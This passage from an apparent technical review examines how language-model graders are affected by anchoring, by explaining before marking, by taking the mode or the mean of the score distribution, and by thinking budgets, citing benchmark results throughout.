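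Prior scores can also disrupt the ranking in a way that shared examples don't. When every answer gets the same examples, $a$ in the formula is the same for all of them. Prior scores differ between answers, so $a$ can differ too, and a weak answer with a high prior score can outrank a strong answer with a low one. The same could happen if a developer retrieves different examples for each answer.

A grader can create such an anchor itself when it gives several marks in one response, because the text it continues then includes its earlier marks. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 mark news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its marks for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

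That correlation alone doesn't prove anchoring, since both marks could reflect a single overall judgement of the summary. In a second, more informative test, Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence to different places in the order and measured how well GPT-3.5's marks for it matched the experts' ranking. The rank correlation was 0.400 when coherence came first, then 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 in the later positions. The decline is small and the models are now old, but the result suggests that earlier marks can make later ones less accurate.

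### How attention could produce the pull

One proposed explanation for the pull of labels involves attention, the operation that lets a language model use earlier parts of its prompt. A model has many attention heads, each of which assigns weights that add up to 1 across all the earlier positions.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, propose that certain heads compare the new item with each labelled example. The more similar the example, the more strongly the head copies its label. If $s_j$ is the similarity between the new item and example $j$, and the rest of the prompt is ignored for simplicity, the total weight on label $y$ is

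$$A(y) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j = y} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k}}$$

If four examples are equally similar to the new item and three are labelled "yes", then "yes" gets 75% of the weight. This would produce majority-label bias, the tendency to choose the most common label among the examples. Models also show recency bias, the tendency to choose the label nearest the end of the prompt. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that information about position inflates $s_j$ for later examples.

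Yu and Ananiadou tested this in two older models, Llama 7B and GPT-J, using sentences with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". In each model, they identified the six attention heads that mattered most for each label. Disabling the six for the correct label reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. When they removed an example, attention moved towards the other label, as the formula predicts. But they call their account a hypothesis, and corrections based on it reduced majority-label bias by only 22% and recency bias by only 17%.

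*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) supports the broad idea but complicates the explanation of both biases. In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, Gao and Gao also found heads that match the new item to earlier examples and copy their labels. These heads favoured recent labels, but in Qwen3 4B about two dozen other heads counteracted the latest label and largely cancelled the bias. When Gao and Gao disabled the counteracting heads, the model leaned towards whichever label came last.

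They also found that extra examples don't always increase attention to the matching labels. In prompts of the same length, attention to these labels rose with their number. In longer prompts, it levelled off, with one head giving 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine. Part of the bias towards the most frequent label came from late layers outside the attention heads.

Copying may not be the main way that models use examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), disabling the attention heads that copy earlier text reduced few-shot accuracy only slightly more than disabling random heads, while disabling heads that carry a compact representation of the task reduced it much more.

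There is good evidence that attention to labels matters when small models sort sentences, but it is unclear how far this explains the biases. None of these experiments tested graders that use a numerical scale. Marks have an order, unlike labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the attention account doesn't explain why examples marked 12 and 14 would make a 13 more likely.

### When an anchor helps

Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that anchors can improve calibration when individual ratings are noisy. They cite *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026), which used ratings of anti-smoking messages by 301 young smokers. Models given a smoker's profile and seven of that person's past ratings predicted the person's other ratings about 12 percentage points more accurately than models with ordinary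 zero-shot or few-shot prompts. The study shows that a person's past ratings help predict their later ones, but it doesn't test whether anchors make human raters more accurate.

A statistical argument supports the claim better. When a mark is mostly noise, moving it towards the average reduces its expected error. Reliability measures how much of the variation in marks reflects real differences between scripts, and for a single Durham marker it was 0.035. A standard estimate of a script's true mark multiplies the marker's deviation from the average by the reliability, so a script marked 10 above the average would be estimated at only 0.35 above. On those essays, bunching the marks around 66 was close to the best way to minimise error, although it could not identify the better scripts.

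Anchoring works only if the anchor is close to the true average. The Durham exemplars had human marks and corrected the models' harsh marking, though a developer could also have corrected it after grading. Kapetanovic and colleagues used prior scores that averaged about 2 for answers they had designed to deserve between 3 and 5.

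## Does explaining first make a grader's marks better or worse?

An explanation written before the mark can influence it, just as an example or a prior score can. The grader can use the reasoning in the explanation to choose a mark, but writing it also commits the grader to one view of the answer.

In most studies that compare model graders with people, asking the grader for an explanation changes agreement very little. Explanations tend to help when the instructions are vague, or when a small model has to choose between two answers. They most clearly lower agreement when small models mark answers one at a time.

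### Early gains, mostly without the reasoning

In 2023, asking for explanations looked like an easy way to improve a model's grading. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 rate news summaries and chatbot replies that people had already rated. They averaged 20 ratings of each text and changed only how the prompt asked for the rating. For the summaries, the table shows the Pearson correlation (how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line) between GPT-3.5's ratings and the human ratings.

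| What the prompt asked for | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Open question ("How coherent is...?") | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Analysing before rating did better than "score only" on all four qualities. Explaining after rating also did better on all four, even though the rating could not draw on the explanation. On coherence, its gain was almost three quarters of the gain from analysing first. The open question also did better than "score only" on three qualities, although GPT-3.5 usually answered it with only a number.

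Much of the improvement therefore came from the wording of the request. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating gives one that is easier to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to people's. "Score only" may also have been a poor prompt. Chiang and Lee found no significant difference between analysing first and explaining afterwards.

Chiang and Lee also tested G-Eval, a method in which a model expands the marking criteria into a list of evaluation steps for the grader's prompt. The steps raised the correlation for three qualities of the summaries but lowered it for fluency, from 0.361 to 0.319. They mostly made no difference on the chatbot replies. Chiang and Lee found this unsurprising because the steps often just paraphrased the criteria.

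*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) provides more recent evidence against explaining first. It used OLMo 2 32B to grade short continuations of text from 0 to 2, and the model agreed more with human annotators when it gave the score before the explanation. Because only the scores were needed, putting them first also cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10.

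### Clear criteria leave less for an explanation to add

The broadest test of asking models to explain before grading found no reliable gain. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection they assembled of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had judged for qualities such as grammar, toxicity and translation accuracy. Their standard prompt gave the model the human annotators' own instructions, when available, and told it not to explain its answer. Chain-of-thought prompts did not systematically improve on the standard prompt, nor did few-shot prompts or paraphrased instructions.

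*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* similarly reports that chain-of-thought instructions brought no major improvement in preliminary tests, so the team ran them on the full set of essays only once.

One reason may be that good instructions already give the grader the help it would get from explaining first. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o mark answers from 1 to 5 on BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark with hand-written criteria for each task. They removed the criteria, the reference answer or both, and averaged five marks each time. The table shows the correlation with human marks.

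| What the prompt included | Mark only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

An explanation made a clear difference only when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer. In that case, GPT-4o probably used the explanation to work out what a good answer looks like. Written criteria were a much better source of that information. Marks given with criteria but without an explanation reached 0.641, while marks given with an explanation but without criteria or a reference reached 0.487.

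Reasoning seems more likely to help with grading competition mathematics, because a grader has to follow a long argument to find the step that fails. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) tested this on two benchmarks of human-graded solutions. Unconstrained reasoning often made the marks less consistent and had no significant effect on performance. Deliberately structured reasoning recovered the loss and often brought the marks closer to the human ones than no reasoning did. The benefit was largest in models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1.

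The most dependable method was to have the grader compare the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. This method ranked in the top three for correlation with human grades on all five models and came first on three. More elaborate methods, including G-Eval and debates between models, consistently did worse than simpler ones. This fits the BIGGEN-Bench results, since a reference answer and a fixed structure both specify what the grader should look for.

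*Mixture of Graders* (2026) compared 13 grading strategies on the same two benchmarks. In 76% of cases, the strategy that turned out to be best for a problem was not the best one overall. The paper treats this as a reason to choose a strategy for each problem, but the 76% figure alone doesn't show that anyone could pick the right one in advance. If all 13 were equally good and differed only by luck, any one of them would fail to be the best on about 92% of problems.

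### Consistency is a separate question

The strongest evidence for explanations comes from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which introduced a test suite called SAGE. Thirteen models judged answers to 650 questions, with six answers per question, and compared every pair in both orders. The main measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The standard prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict, and a follow-up experiment asked for the verdict alone.

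Removing the explanation made ten of the 13 graders less consistent on easy pairs, where the answers came from models of very different ability. The share of these pairs on which Llama 3.1 8B gave contradictory judgments rose from 22.1% to 36.4%. On hard pairs, where one model wrote all six answers, seven graders became less consistent and six became more consistent. Qwen3 30B's rate of contradictions rose from 41.3% to 64.9%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 46.7% to 34.9%.

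The paper's explanation for this split, that weaker models need to explain first more than stronger ones do, is only partly convincing. GPT-4o mini was among the least consistent graders on hard pairs, yet it improved without an explanation, while GPT-5-Chat got slightly worse. The list also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which reason by default, so the shorter prompt may have removed only their visible explanations.

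None of these figures measures agreement with people. The SAGE team argues that consistency can stand in for accuracy, because their measure had a rank correlation of 0.89 with error rates on RewardBench 2 across the 13 models. This shows that better graders tend to be more consistent, but not that a prompt that makes one grader more consistent also makes it more accurate.

Explanations can make a grader's marks more consistent without making them agree much more with people's. In the BIGGEN-Bench experiment, when GPT-4o had a reference answer but no criteria, explanations raised the agreement between its repeated marks from 0.818 to 0.909, on a chance-corrected scale like Cohen's kappa. Its correlation with people rose by only 0.021.

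The SAGE graders were more consistent with a different kind of reasoning, in which a model wrote a rubric once for each question and then used it for every pair. Contradictions on hard pairs fell by 16.1%. The team concludes that graders otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. A grader that writes a new explanation for each pair can still do this, which may be why structured reasoning did better than free reasoning on the mathematics benchmarks.

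### Mode and mean

Explanations can also remove information that a grader would otherwise provide. Before a model writes a mark, it assigns a probability to every possible mark. Developers usually take the mode of this score distribution, which is the likeliest mark, and discard the rest. They could instead take the mean, which weights each mark $s$ by its probability $P(s)$:

$$\text{mean} = \sum_{s} s \, P(s)$$

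Suppose a grader gives answer A a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 5 with probability 0.45, and gives answer B a 4 with probability 0.8 and a 5 with probability 0.2. The answers tie if each is scored by its most likely mark, which is 4 for both. Scoring by the mean also takes into account A's higher probability of a 5, so A wins by 4.45 to 4.2.

*TrustJudge* (2025) states formally that many different score distributions share the same mode, so taking the mode discards information that the mean partly keeps. The mean also loses information, since an even split between 3 and 5 has the same mean as a certain 4.

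*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how much it matters whether a grader explains first. The graders were GPT-4o and three much smaller models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, and Prometheus 2 7B, which is specialised for grading. They judged 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous. A correct choice scored 1 and a tie scored 0.5.

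Each grader judged the two answers in three formats, with and without a brief explanation first. It marked them separately from 1 to 9, marked both in one prompt, or named the better one. With MT-Bench and the four sections of RewardBench counted separately, there are 120 comparisons between mean and mode. The mean was more accurate in 92 of them.

Ties explain most of the gain from using the mean mark instead of the mode. When GPT-4o marked RewardBench answers separately without explaining, its modes tied on 17% of pairs. A tie earns half a point, but the mean picked the right answer on 72% of those pairs, which should raise accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. Llama's modes tied on 35% of pairs, and switching to the mean raised its accuracy by 7.1 points.

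A finer scale does not stop modes from tying. When Wang and colleagues asked for marks from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and the accuracy of the mode fell to 81.7%. Graders probably favour a small set of familiar numbers whatever the scale. Rounding the mean to a whole number worked much better on the finer scale, with ties on only 3% of pairs.

Developers who can't see a model's probabilities can approximate the mean by sampling several marks and averaging them. Yamauchi and colleagues sampled five marks per answer. In all 12 settings they tried, the average correlated better with human marks than the most common mark did.

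### How an explanation narrows the score distribution

When the mean was used as the mark, graders in the experiment by Wang and colleagues did better without explaining first in 30 of 40 scoring cases. These cases cover both formats that ask for marks. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when graders marked the two answers separately.

| Grader | Mode, with explanation | Mode, without | Mean, with explanation | Mean, without |
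|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Explaining first made the three small models' marks much worse but barely affected GPT-4o's. For GPT-4o, an explanation helped slightly when the team took the mode as the mark and hurt slightly when they took the mean. A developer who looked only at the written marks would have kept the explanation, but the best result came from dropping it and using the mean.

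Wang and colleagues call the mechanism sharpening. An answer usually has several defensible assessments. A grader might call it accurate and deserving of a 5, or accurate but too brief and deserving of a 4. If the mark comes first, its probabilities can reflect both assessments, but if the explanation comes first, the grader has to write one of them down. If it writes that the answer is too brief, almost all the probability moves to 4.

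The measured distributions fit this account. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged about 0.8 marks on the nine-point scale without an explanation and about 0.3 with one (0.103 and 0.039 when marks are rescaled to run from 0 to 1). The distribution was narrower after an explanation for every grader and format for which the team published these figures.

In the earlier example, suppose the grader writes that A and B are both accurate but too brief, and then gives each a 4 with probability 0.99. Both means are now 4.01. The modes were already tied, so the explanation changes nothing if the developer uses the mode, but if the developer uses the mean, it removes the only sign that A was better. This would explain why dropping the explanation raised average accuracy by 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode.

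Wang and colleagues note that sharpening does improve performance on numerical reasoning, where one answer is right and confidence in it is useful. But the quality of an essay or a chatbot's reply is more often a matter of degree.

GPT-4o showed a similar pattern when it ranked whole lists of answers. On MT-Bench, its rankings were 86.8% accurate when it wrote the list directly and 83.7% accurate when it first compared the answers two at a time. On RM-Bench, another preference benchmark, accuracy was 69.9% with direct ranking and 62.4% with comparisons first. The comparisons may have acted like an explanation, committing the grader to many small verdicts before it produced the final order.

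### One explanation or several

Wang and colleagues gave each grader a single explanation per judgement, and always the one it reached by choosing the likeliest next word. That matters, because the missing uncertainty may still show up as differences between explanations. For a grader that explains first, the total variance of its mark $s$ over all the explanations $r$ it might write splits into two parts:

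$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid r)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid r]\big)$$

The variance in a grader's marks comes partly from the uncertainty that remains after it writes an explanation, and partly from disagreement between explanations. A single run can reveal only the first part. If the explanation practically settles the mark, nearly all the variance comes from disagreement between explanations, which a developer who runs the grader only once won't see.

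Suppose 55% of the explanations a grader might write for answer A always lead to a mark of 4 and the other 45% always lead to a 5, while for answer B the split is 80% and 20%. If the grader always writes its most likely explanation, both answers get a 4, and the tie scores half a point. If it writes one random explanation for each answer, the expected score is 0.625. Averaging the marks from five random explanations for each answer raises the expected score to about 0.80.

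Averaging may be why other studies found no harm from explaining first. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 ratings and Yamauchi and colleagues averaged five, so both recovered some of the spread in scores that is lost with a single explanation. This remains a guess, because no experiment here compares one explanation with many while also tracking the score distribution. Wang and colleagues say they did not try averaging many explanations.

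Averaging marks over several explanations also takes a lot of compute. At the lengths recorded for OLMo 2, one explained judgement produces as many tokens as 15 marks given without explanation. Taking the mean of the model's distribution over unexplained marks needs only one short run.

The BIGGEN-Bench results suggest that averaging several marks can provide part of the benefit of explaining first. When GPT-4o had a reference answer but no criteria, explaining first raised its correlation with human marks by 0.064 using its single most likely output, but by only 0.021 using the average of five marks.

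### Choosing between two answers

Explaining first usually helped when graders picked the better of two answers instead of giving marks. Without an explanation, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench and from 80.0% to 76.5% on MT-Bench. Mistral's fell by 4.8 and 8.0 points, respectively. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell slightly on MT-Bench, but it rose from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench.

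Without an explanation, Prometheus fell furthest, from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the lack of reasoning can't fully account for the drop. The prompt may have suited Prometheus badly, or left it with a strong bias that had little to do with quality.

Wang and colleagues argue that comparing two texts is harder than marking one, so a small model making comparisons gains more from reasoning than it loses through sharpening. Their results for an intermediate format, in which the grader marks both answers in one prompt, support this. The small models no longer needed an explanation in this format, and Llama did better without one, scoring 76.8% on RewardBench against 72.1% with one. Marking each answer in turn may provide enough intermediate work to make an explanation unnecessary.

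Making a grader's preference more extreme also does less harm when the grader is choosing between two options. A 55% preference for one option produces the same winner as a 95% preference, so the result changes only if the preference crosses 50%.

The probabilities are still useful when the grader sees each pair in both orders. Suppose it prefers A with 90% probability when A comes first, but with only 45% when A comes second. Its two verdicts conflict, which normally counts as a tie, but the average probability of 67.5% favours A. When Llama wrote an explanation and could declare a tie, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. A developer using this format can therefore keep the explanation and still use the probabilities.

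However, Wang and colleagues also found that explanations made severe position bias more common, which seems to conflict with the SAGE results on easy pairs. The experiments used different models, prompts and measures, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

### Doubts about the mechanism

Sharpening explains well how slight preferences disappear, but it does not explain all the losses, because the drop in standard deviation is a poor guide to the drop in accuracy. On RewardBench, explaining first cut GPT-4o's standard deviation by 62% and its accuracy by only 0.6 points. It cut Llama's standard deviation by less, 41%, but its accuracy by 6.6 points.

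All three small models' modes were also more accurate without an explanation, by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even though the mode makes no use of the spread. The models' explanations may have contained mistakes. A small model that misreads a proof in its explanation, for example, may then give a mark that fits the misreading. On the RewardBench section that covers maths and code, where reasoning ought to help most, Llama's accuracy with the mean was 70.2% with an explanation and 81.9% without.

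The experiment also used only one prompt for each format and asked for a brief explanation. The structured reasoning that worked on competition mathematics might have done better. The team kept only the MT-Bench pairs on which people were unanimous, which excluded many of the close calls, so half of the evidence is of little use for judging how graders handle them.

All four graders date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have directly repeated the test with newer models. The small models, whose grading worsened most, are far weaker than the graders developers would choose today. GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, barely changed. Many newer models also reason by default, and training may produce better reasoning than a prompt can. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), small Qwen 3 models were more accurate on RewardBench with thinking mode on than with it off, even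 when prompts meant to improve their answers were added.

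## Does a longer thinking budget improve grading?

Developers train reasoning models mostly on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers. Because that training rewards solving problems, the skill may not carry over to grading other people's solutions.

A thinking budget given in tokens only sets a maximum, so a grader with 8,000 tokens available may use a few hundred.

Graders are usually more accurate with some thinking than with none, especially when they have to work out for themselves whether an answer is right. More thinking beyond that often adds little and can lower accuracy. The best-documented losses come from small but capable graders that had the correct answer in the prompt.

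### Switching thinking on

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* provides the strongest case for thinking. It tested Qwen 3 models on RewardBench with thinking mode on and off, and compared thinking with other ways of helping the grader. The table shows the results for the model with 4 billion parameters, which averaged 79.1% across RewardBench's four sections without thinking or other help. The compute figures cover only the grader.

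| Addition | Gain in average accuracy | Compute, compared with no addition |
|---|---|---|
| Combining repeated gradings | 0.9 points | 3.0 times |
| Seven graded examples | 4.5 points | 8.2 times |
| A rubric | 4.9 points | 1.3 times |
| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 points | 1.4 times |
| Thinking mode | 10.5 points | 1.8 times |

The examples take so much compute because each contains a question and two full answers, which the grader has to read every time. The difference in price may be smaller than the difference in compute, because providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and they can store a fixed set of examples between gradings.

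Nearly all of the gain from thinking came from two sections. Thinking raised accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1% on maths and code, and from 60.1% to 78.8% on a set of deliberately difficult chat comparisons. It added one point on ordinary chat and 3.5 points on safety. But on safety, seven examples did better than thinking at all three model sizes, and the 4B model reached 95.3% with a rubric, compared with 87.7% with thinking. The safety rubric defined a proper refusal, a policy that a grader can't derive through more thinking.

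Thinking also helped little when the model was too weak for the task. With or without thinking, the smallest grader, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on safety and the difficult chat comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar split between subjects. They tested Qwen 3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with and without thinking, on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The extra tokens helped most in maths and code. On safety and knowledge, thinking helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

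Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases and describe three patterns. Thinking helped when the grader had to verify something, such as an intermediate step in a calculation. It made no difference when the better answer was obvious, as with short factual questions, where both modes usually agreed. It made grading worse when the grader widened the assessment to include irrelevant considerations. These patterns fit the split between subjects, but a selection of cases can't show how common each one is.

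### Small graders that already have the answer

The largest test of thinking budgets had almost the opposite result on mathematics. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 graders with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 families. They graded answers from two models, one of which, Llama 3.1 8B, was also a grader. The questions came from eight datasets, three on maths, two on science, and three on general reasoning, such as working out what a pronoun refers to.

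Each grader received the question, the correct answer and the student's solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. For maths, the correct answer came with a worked solution. Each grader made 64,824 judgments in each of two settings. One setting allowed 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and the other allowed up to 8,192 tokens for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. Three models always reason before answering and can't reach a verdict within 10 tokens, so the comparison covers the other 13.

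The table shows seven of the 13. The last two columns average the published figures for the three datasets in each subject.

| Grader | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens | Change on maths | Change on general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.55% | 87.17% | −2.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 87.93% | −2.6 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 87.81% | −2.6 | +11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.79% | 83.70% | −2.2 | −7.9 |
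| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.11% | 85.96% | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.45% | 86.62% | −1.5 | +21.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.15% | 65.53% | +29.0 | +16.2 |

Quick verdicts were more accurate on maths for eight of the 13 graders, while reasoning was more accurate on general questions for eight of the 13. Most of Phi-4's loss in accuracy came from one dataset, GSM-Plus, a set of altered school maths problems, where it fell from 96.98% to 90.32%. On the other seven datasets its accuracy changed by less than 1.3 points. Qwen2.5-7B also got worse on GSM-Plus, but it improved by more than 20 points on each of the science and general datasets.

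Laddha and colleagues conclude that the task, not the grader's ability, determines whether reasoning helps, but their figures suggest that ability matters too. On maths, the eight graders that lost accuracy all averaged at least 94% accuracy with quick verdicts, and the five that gained all started below 90%. On general reasoning, the six graders that started below 75% all gained, while five of the seven that started higher lost accuracy, one of them negligibly. A grader whose quick verdicts are nearly always right has little room to improve, and reasoning can still lead it to a wrong verdict.

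When Qwen2.5-3B reasoned before grading, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus and from 91.3% to 79.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The error analysis found that the new errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer. The grader followed the student's plausible steps and accepted the wrong answer, even though the correct one was in its prompt.

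However, the two settings differed in their instructions as well as their length. The quick prompt told graders to look only at the final answer, which would prevent this mistake. Some of the losses may therefore come from reading the student's working rather than from the extra tokens. Testing a grader that reasons at length under the same final-answer instruction would help separate the two causes. Testing several budgets between 10 and 8,192 tokens would also show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly, but Laddha and colleagues leave that test to future work.

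The method used to score the graders also favoured quick verdicts. A program, not a person, judged each solution by extracting the student's final answer and comparing it with the correct one. If a student reached the right answer through faulty working, a grader that rejected the solution for that reason was marked wrong, even though a teacher might have agreed with it.

The program may also have made mistakes. With 8,192 tokens, six graders from two families all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice dataset. The graders had the correct answer and only needed to compare it with the student's, although Laddha and colleagues say the dataset is hard because it needs common sense. The similar scores could mean that the program misread about a fifth of the students' answers, or that the graders all misread the same ones.

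The reference answer may help explain why the results on maths differ. In the RewardBench tests, the grader had no reference and usually had to do some of the maths to decide which of two solutions was right, whereas in the test by Laddha and colleagues it could compare two numbers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* provides some support for this explanation. Without thinking, its 4B model gained 8.6 points of accuracy on maths and code from a reference answer alone, almost half as much as it gained from thinking. In the BIGGEN-Bench results described earlier, a written explanation likewise helped GPT-4o's grading most when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference.

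### Ratings, framing and group verdicts

One part of the SLMJury study did use human marks. The graders rated 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, all with the 8,192-token limit. Phi-4's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.520 with those of human experts, compared with 0.479 for Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with further training to reason. On 80 conversations from MT-Bench, the study instead compared the graders' ratings with the scores of two much larger models, and the correlations were 0.215 for Phi-4 and 0.570 for Phi-4-Reasoning. The version trained to reason therefore agreed slightly less with people but much more with other models, though this comparison is only suggestive because the texts and tasks also differed.

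Laddha and colleagues also gave five graders different system prompts, such as ones telling them to be strict or lenient. A larger thinking budget widened the spread between the best and worst prompts for three graders but narrowed it for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. The strict prompt lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 1.4 points with a budget of 10 tokens and by 11.9 points with 8,192, because the model began to reject correct answers.

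*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* also found that thinking made Qwen3-4B a more consistent grader. When the prompt included a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, its consistency was 91.8% with thinking and 86.6% without.

Using several graders added little. Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best graders, with each jury deciding by majority vote. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than Phi-4 alone, and the worst was right 88.82% of the time. The team attributes this to the best graders making mostly the same mistakes. If some of those apparent mistakes are due to the program's own errors, no jury could have avoided them.

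Debate lowered accuracy. Three graders gave verdicts, criticised each other's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. All seven combinations run with the full budget were 0.7 to 3.3 points less accurate than their strongest member alone. The best debate, between three copies of Qwen3-4B, reached 87.04% accuracy, compared with 87.81% for one copy. In 35% to 40% of the cases where the copies disagreed at first, wrong arguments won over a copy that had been right.

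When graders differ in ability, the strongest one alone is hard to beat. A debate between Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B scored 84.52%, 3.3 points below the best of the three but about one point above their average.

### Early gains and plateaus

Testing only two settings can't show how grading quality changes between them. Some studies have tried several thinking budgets, or compared moderate thinking with much more.

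*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared graders with human experts on olympiad proofs. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) had graders choose between two answers to questions about roughly 100 hours of video. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a GPT model could notice omissions from clinical notes. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared models' marks for translations and summaries with human marks.

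| Grader | Task | Measure | Results, from smallest budget to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Proofs | Pass/fail agreement with people | 0.72, 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proofs | Pass/fail agreement with people | 0.840, 0.840 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Answers about videos | Accuracy | 51.7%, 59.2%, 59.5%, 59.7% |
| GPT model, plain prompt | Omissions in clinical notes | Share of pairs in the right order | 0.570, 0.641, 0.670 |
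| o3-mini | English–German translations | Correlation with people | 0.471, 0.517, 0.577 |
| o3-mini | News summaries | Correlation with people | 0.335, 0.333, 0.337 |

For the proofs, each grader saw the problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, and Grayzel counted a mark of 6 or 7 out of 7 as a pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and about 10,400 at its high setting. The high setting changed ten of its 200 pass/fail decisions, but the changes cancelled out. The cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61, and the rank correlation with human marks went from 0.714 to 0.704.

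On a different sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 12 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its minimal one. Grayzel's published counts imply that a grader that failed every proof in that sample would have scored 0.685, only slightly below the model's score at minimal effort.

Grayzel calls reasoning effort a "model-specific lever", but the two models also started with different amounts of thinking. GPT-OSS-120B began with almost none, while Gemini's lower setting already allowed a fair amount. Both results would fit a pattern in which more thinking improves grading a lot at first and then very little. Thinking can also help a grader that has a reference solution, as it did for GPT-OSS-120B. A valid proof can differ from the reference, so the grader has to follow the argument instead of just checking for a match, as it would with a final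 answer.

More thinking can't remove disagreements that come from the marking scale. Grayzel's graders could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, while people also gave marks in between. Three cheaper graders marked all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark and unanimously passed 45 that people had failed. People had given 32 of those a 4 or a 5, marks the graders could not use.

In the video test, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed both the early rise and the plateau. It was barely better than chance with minimal thinking and gained 7.5 points at low effort. Going from low to high effort nearly doubled its output, from 1,035 to 1,948 tokens, but added only half a point. With 630 pairs of answers, the margin of error is about four points, so the settings from low to high effort are indistinguishable.

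The grader often lacked evidence that more thinking could not supply. No model can take in 100 hours of video at once, so a search system picked 128 frames for each question. Islam and Song inspected 100 pairs that the four strongest graders all got wrong. In about 61, the search missed the relevant part of the video, and in another 15 it found the right part but the selected frames missed the key moment. Only 16 were reasoning errors. When Flash-Lite received frames from just the two relevant segments, its accuracy rose to 63.9%, a bigger gain than any increase in thinking beyond the low setting produced.

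### Thinking needs a procedure

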